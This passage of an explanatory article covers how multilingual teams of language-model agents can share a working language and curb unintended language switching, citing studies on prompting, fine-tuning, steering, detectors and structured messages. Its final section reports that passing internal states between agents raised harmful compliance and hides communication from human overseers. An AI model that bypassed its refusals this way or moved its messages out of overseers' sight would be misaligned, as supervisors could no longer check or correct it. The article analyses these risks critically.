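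The objection is strongest when translation replaces work on making models good at more languages, which is the main concern of Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos. It is weaker as advice for someone building a team with today's models. A team that counts crates loses little by working in English, but one that gives legal advice, writes condolence letters or interprets a contract could lose something that accuracy scores wouldn't measure.

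### Which language to share

If the documents, the request and the answer are all in one language that the model handles well, the agents should normally work in that language. Agents answering Spanish questions from Spanish files would gain little by switching to English, and the translation could mangle names. Their instructions and tool descriptions can still be in English. If the model handles the language badly, as it might with Yoruba, translating into English is probably worth the errors it introduces, preferably with a stronger translator and with the original text still available to the agents that need it.

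When the documents are in several languages, some agent has to translate, and a shared working language reduces the number of language pairs involved. A team with five working languages has 5 × 4 = 20 pairings of a writer's language with a different reader's language, and each can go wrong differently. If English is one of the five and every agent writes its notes in English, only four pairings remain, one from each of the other languages into English. Each agent also translates with the whole document available, rather than just a colleague's short message. In the warehouse example, the researcher would read "3/11" in the Spanish papers, where the surrounding text makes the date format obvious, and write "3 November" for the planner. If nine of ten documents are in Spanish, sharing Spanish instead of English leaves less to translate.

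When users speak several languages, the team can still work in one, because users never see most of what the agents write to each other. Only the agent that talks to users needs to change language. This is close to the *SEATauBench* set-up in which success fell from 62% to 61%. With GPT-5 mini as the agent, however, serious errors occurred in 38.3% of all-English conversations and in 39.8% to 47.7% of those in the other languages, although the simulated customers also made more mistakes in those languages. In the warehouse team, the checker would read and check the planner's answer in English and use Hindi only for its notes to Delhi.

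## Other remedies and how far they have been tested

A shared working language does not help much if an agent switches to another language, writes the shared one badly or grades other agents' work unfairly. Other remedies address these problems separately, but most of the evidence for them comes from single models. The exception is having agents exchange internal states, which researchers have tried on teams, though on English tasks.

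| Remedy | Source of loss it could reduce | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the instructions | Misread handoffs after an unplanned switch | Single models |
| Training a model not to switch | Misread handoffs after an unplanned switch | Single models |
| Steering internal states | Misread handoffs after an unplanned switch | Single models |
| A language detector that triggers a rewrite | Misread handoffs after an unplanned switch | The detector alone |
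| Published language lists and refusal | Weaker individual work | Nothing yet |
| Putting answers into one language before marking | Misweighted contributions | No mixed-language team |
| Structured fields | Misread handoffs | No mixed-language team |
| Exchange of internal states | Misread handoffs | Teams on English tasks |

### Naming the language

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent which language to write in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on prompts that mixed Korean and English but didn't specify the language of the answer. Native speakers had agreed on which language a user would expect. The models answered in that language 61% to 86% of the time when a sentence in one language contained phrases from the other, and 58% to 68% of the time when the instruction and the text were in different languages. When the prompt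 named the language, all five models almost always used it.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that a one-line instruction hardly changed how often three models returned to English. The results may differ because their instruction gave a rule (answer in the language of the latest message), while the one in OLA named a language, and because they tested long conversations instead of single prompts. A designer should therefore probably write "answer in English" rather than a general rule, and check that it still works late in a run.

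When given English sentences with Korean phrases, the models were also more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word. A handoff that ends in a Spanish product name might lead to a Spanish reply, and putting the language instruction at the end might prevent that.

### Training a model not to switch

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features are active almost exclusively in one language. The researchers found that the Chinese feature grew stronger just before a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese, and that subtracting it made the switch less likely.

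They then added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, f(x) − α)

Here f(x) is the strength of an unwanted language's feature while the model processes text in another language, α is the feature's usual strength in that other language, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as f(x) stays at or below α. The table shows the share of answers with an unexpected language switch after ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with the penalty.

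| Model | To Chinese | To Russian | To Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74% → 0.42% | 0.57% → 0.22% | 3.45% → 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78% → 0.41% | 0.12% → 0.01% | 0.81% → 0.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16% → 0.28% | 0.67% → 0.28% | 0.57% → 0.46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% → 0.22% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.36% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% → 0.66% | 0.16% → 0.07% | 0.43% → 0.07% |

The researchers also used a smaller training set, bringing the total to 30 such comparisons, and the rate fell by more than half in 23 of them. Changes in scores on other benchmarks ranged from −2.9 to +4.1 points. If slips are independent, Qwen3-1.7B's improvement in Chinese would cut the share of 50-message runs with at least one slip from 33% to 10%.

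The main gap in this evidence is that Deng and colleagues did not measure switches into English, the language agents mostly slip into. They counted characters from the wrong script, a method that cannot distinguish English from Spanish. Penalising English features might also backfire, because an agent working in Hindi still has to write English tool names.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders from the team that makes the Qwen models, includes the same training method. Its figures for the two Qwen3 models are the ones in the table, so they are not a second test. It also reports one case in which a model mixed Chinese into an English answer and suppressing a single Chinese feature removed the Chinese.

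### Right answer, wrong language

A model can give the right answer in the wrong language or the wrong answer in the right language. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. When the instructions were in English and the exam question was in another language, Qwen-3-32B got 60.5% of the questions right but used the question's language only 8.4% of the time. (With English instructions, an English answer is hardly unreasonable.)

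The researchers compared the model's internal states layer by layer and found that the same question in Spanish and English produced similar states in the early and middle layers, diverging only near the end. So they retrained just the last two layers, 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters, on worked answers to questions about business subjects. On other subjects, the model then used the question's language 99.6% of the time and answered 74.4% of questions correctly. Retraining the whole model gave 99.9% and 78.8%. The gain in accuracy may come from the worked reasoning in the training examples rather than from better language control.

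After the same treatment, Bloom-7.1B, an older model, answered 99.6% of mathematics problems in the right language but got only 2.0% of them right. A team should therefore not aim for the right language alone. Another agent running on the same model can often still use a correct answer in an unexpected language, but a wrong answer is useless and harder to notice than an unexpected language.

### Steering internal states

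Steering leaves the model as it is and adjusts its internal state while it writes. For *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) ran the same sentences in several languages through two small models. Since the meaning was constant, the states differed mainly by language, and a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) found the direction v along which they differed most. The researchers then changed each new state h:

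h′ = h + s × ((h − m) · v) × v

Here m is the average state and s is the steering strength. At s = −1, the language component disappears. The best settings were mostly between −2 and −5, which pushed the state well past the average, to the opposite side.

The test texts began in English and switched to another language halfway. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B's continuations scored between 0.59 and 0.81 on an index of language mixing, depending on the language. With the strongest steering they scored between 0.01 and 0.11, compared with 0.02 for purely English texts. But small changes in s could make the model repeat itself endlessly, and the researchers did not check whether the continuations still made sense.

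*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports tests on seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one test, the researcher tried to make Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese while it answered 200 easy science questions.

| Method | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a usable final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
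| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy under moderate steering came from answers in an unusable format. Of the usable answers, 92.5% were correct. This is somewhat reassuring when a model is used as a chatbot, but less so when it is part of a team, because the next agent may have nothing to work with if the final answer is missing.

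In all eight comparisons that involved English, steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. For Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs succeeded when steered towards English and 6.6% when steered away from it. So the method is better suited to keeping a team in English than to keeping one in Hindi, which requires steering away from English. Even in one of the most successful groups of outputs, only 13 of 18 kept the facts of the unsteered answer.

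A gentler steering method might do less damage. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that estimates from a model's internal state which language it is about to produce. If the estimate is outside the desired range, the method makes the smallest change that brings it into that range. Otherwise, it changes nothing. For most of the models tested, this worked at least as well as a standard steering method and needed much less tuning. However, all steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude don't normally have.

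### Checking messages before they go out

A team could also run a language detector on every message and ask the sender to rewrite any that appear to be in the wrong language. This works with closed models too, but its weakness is that the detector can flag messages that are already in the right language.

Mukherjee and colleagues audited GlotLID, the language detector they used in their study, on 2,010 short texts in 201 languages. It gave exactly the right label for 81.4% of the texts, no decision for 9.1%, and a different label for the remaining 9.5%. About 13 languages had mismatches only because GlotLID and the test data divide dialects or scripts differently. If that explains every miss in those languages, up to 6.5 of the 9.5 percentage points are not real errors.

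Suppose a team sends 1,000 messages, 20 of them (GPT-4o's 2% rate) are in the wrong language, and the detector catches all 20.

| When the detector raises an alarm | False alarms among 980 correct messages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Any result except the expected label | 182 | 10% |
| Any wrong label, but not "no decision" | 93 | 18% |
| As above, with related dialects and scripts accepted | about 30 at best | about 40% |

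False alarms waste time and can also do harm, because a rewrite can spoil a good message. If 3% of rewrites introduce an error, the strictest rule would spoil about 6 messages (3% of 202). That rule is then worth using only if more than 6 of the 20 wrong-language messages would have misled someone, which is far from certain because many slips are harmless remarks. The most lenient rule would spoil only one or two messages.

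These rates are probably too pessimistic for most teams, because the audit weighted all 201 languages equally. Telling only English from Hindi is much easier. Surprisingly, GlotLID did no worse on the languages with the least digital text than it did on average.

A detector also misses a lot. It labels the whole message, so one Spanish word in an English tool call can get through, and it would not flag "3/11". In their tests, Michaelov and colleagues use the language label but add that the wording must not be much harder to predict than normal text in that language, and the meaning must be closer to a correct reference answer than to a wrong one. A team could apply the predictability check to live messages, but it rarely has a reference answer for the meaning check.

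### Published language lists and refusal

If a model can't write isiZulu properly, checking that its message is in isiZulu does not help. It would be better for the team to know this in advance and give the job to another agent, but asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. When models are asked to list the languages they can use, their answers change with the wording of the question. English was the only language in all 20 of Llama 4 Maverick's lists. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never listed more than 18 languages, yet it was the best of the five models at keeping to the requested language when that language had very little digital text.

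Some of the evidence on self-reports is weaker than it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 denied knowing Tagalog and then translated it correctly. But the question they quote, "Can you write or speak Q34057?", uses a database code instead of the language's name, so "no" was a fair answer. The evidence from unstable lists does not depend on this example.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that providers publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, with quality and safety test results for each language. The model should refuse requests in unlisted languages and suggest an alternative, such as a better-supported language or a human. In a team of agents, a refusal would be much more useful than a fluent but wrong message, because the planner could reassign the task. Agent2Agent's public descriptions of agents would be a natural place for such a list.

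It is hard to decide which languages belong on the list. The researchers give the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is good at Spanish and Portuguese may follow instructions in Mirandese but write it badly. A single yes or no would either let the model write bad Mirandese or stop it from reading clear Mirandese, so the list would have to treat reading, writing and probably marking separately. Refusal also disadvantages speakers of small languages, who may prefer an imperfect answer to none.

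The larger aim behind the proposal is multilingualism by design. An early example is Aya-23, whose developers chose to cover 23 languages in more depth rather than a hundred superficially. This is the only remedy here that could address the cause of weaker individual work. But it doesn't necessarily make a model a fair judge. Aya-Expanse-32B, from the same family, nearly always favoured English answers in *Fairness or Fluency?*. Mukherjee and colleagues also see an unsolved conflict between sharing as much as possible across languages, which helps the small ones, and preserving what is particular to each.

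### Fairer marking

A team can translate all answers into one language before the agents judge them, so that an answer's language doesn't influence its score. Lai's study of debates provides indirect support for this, as most of the apparent difference between Chinese and English debates disappeared once both were in English.

Translation can unfairly raise or lower marks by improving a half-wrong Quechua answer or garbling a correct one. If only the non-English answers are translated, they may also read less naturally than the English ones, so the original bias could return in a weaker form. Having the same model rephrase the English answers would make the comparison fairer, but could introduce errors into those too.

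Another option is to correct the marks instead of the answers. Suppose Quechua answers average 2.8 and English ones 3.9. Adding 1.1 to every Quechua mark would remove the bias, but also any real difference in quality. A better correction would use practice questions with known answers. If *correct* Quechua answers get 0.6 less than correct English ones, the team would add only 0.6. For multiple-choice questions like those in the May experiment, the judges could see just the chosen option and the key calculation, which would leave little language to bias their marks.

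### Structured fields

Mukherjee and colleagues also ask whether agents need to use human language with each other. The oldest alternative is a fixed message format. Zhou and colleagues point to KQML and ACL, two languages for software agents that predate language models. Both give each type of message a defined meaning, preconditions and expected effects. Newer standards such as Agent2Agent also structure messages, but the content is still mostly prose.

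In the warehouse example, the researcher could fill in three fields, "free places" (10,500), "available from" (2026-11-03) and "source" (page 4 of the contract). The planner could then no longer read the date as 11 March. In the Diplomacy games, a destination field would have kept the abbreviation ENG unchanged from one language to another. People can also read such messages in any language into which someone has translated the field names.

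But fields only preserve the kinds of information their designer anticipated. If the contract says the space is free "unless the current tenant renews", that condition may be lost because there is no field for it, while a prose message would probably have included it. Fields also don't stop a researcher from subtracting the other tenant's crates twice, and agents sometimes fill them in using the wrong language, as Kuang and colleagues saw with tool calls.

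### Passing internal states directly

Agents can also skip words altogether. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) traces this idea back to CIPHER, which Pham and colleagues published in 2024. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Instead of choosing one token, CIPHER sends an average of the embeddings, weighted by how likely each token was. If the sender is torn between "libre" (60%) and "disponible" (40%), it transmits

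0.6 × e(libre) + 0.4 × e(disponible)

Later methods send more information. Interlat, from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), passes the sender's final-layer states to the receiver through a small trained adapter. LatentMAS sends the key-value cache, which holds results from every layer for all the text a model has processed. According to Liu, the receiver can then continue as if it had read the sender's context itself. This is easiest between copies of one model, since their caches have the same shape. The Tower of Babel problem concerns teams of such copies, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to them.

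In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) compared communication through text with communication through internal states in three teams of different small models. Trained links converted one model's states for use by the next. The last column shows how far the teams complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Team | Messages | Mathematics | Science | Time | Harmful compliance |
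|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Text | 51.5% | 33.7% | 2.65 s | 4.4 |
| Two agents | Internal states | 65.3% | 35.7% | 1.96 s | 31.1 |
| Chain of three | Text | 58.3% | 26.6% | 2.30 s | 3.2 |
| Chain of three | Internal states | 59.5% | 30.2% | 1.84 s | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | Text | 80.6% | 34.7% | 8.44 s | 12.5 |
| Two experts and a summariser | Internal states | 76.8% | 43.2% | 3.34 s | 20.8 |

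Accuracy was higher with the links than with text messages in five of six comparisons, but only the links had been trained on example tasks. The rise in harmful compliance is more worrying, because the links had not been trained on harmful material. In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiver began its answer to a harmful request with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the links. Changing the channel can apparently shift an agent's behaviour, as changing the language can.

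These tasks were in English, so they leave open whether internal states would get around a language barrier. Internal states can still carry information about language, since Goncharov and colleagues could tell two languages apart with 96% to 100% accuracy from a single number computed from the final layer, which is the layer Interlat transmits. Middle-layer states look more promising because Tamo and colleagues found them much more alike across languages. One could test this by having one copy of a model read Spanish documents and pass its states to a copy that works in English, then comparing the result with the results of sending a Spanish text message and an English one.

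The drawback is that people can't read what the agents send each other. Even the shorthand in GlossoGen consisted of characters that someone could log and try to decode, whereas a cache is millions of numbers. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to protect a cache's integrity in transit, but the watermark doesn't show what the cache means. Agents can also send text alongside the states, and *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites hybrid designs meant to keep more control than a purely internal exchange. But the supervisor then has to trust that the text matches the states.

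Exchanging internal states seems a poor trade-off for a team like the one at the warehouse. Its serious errors concern dates, quantities and conditions. Fields with a short written note would cover most of those and leave a record that the office in Delhi can check. Internal states are more useful when agents exchange long chains of reasoning that text would shorten too much, provided someone can verify the final answer without knowing how the team reached it.
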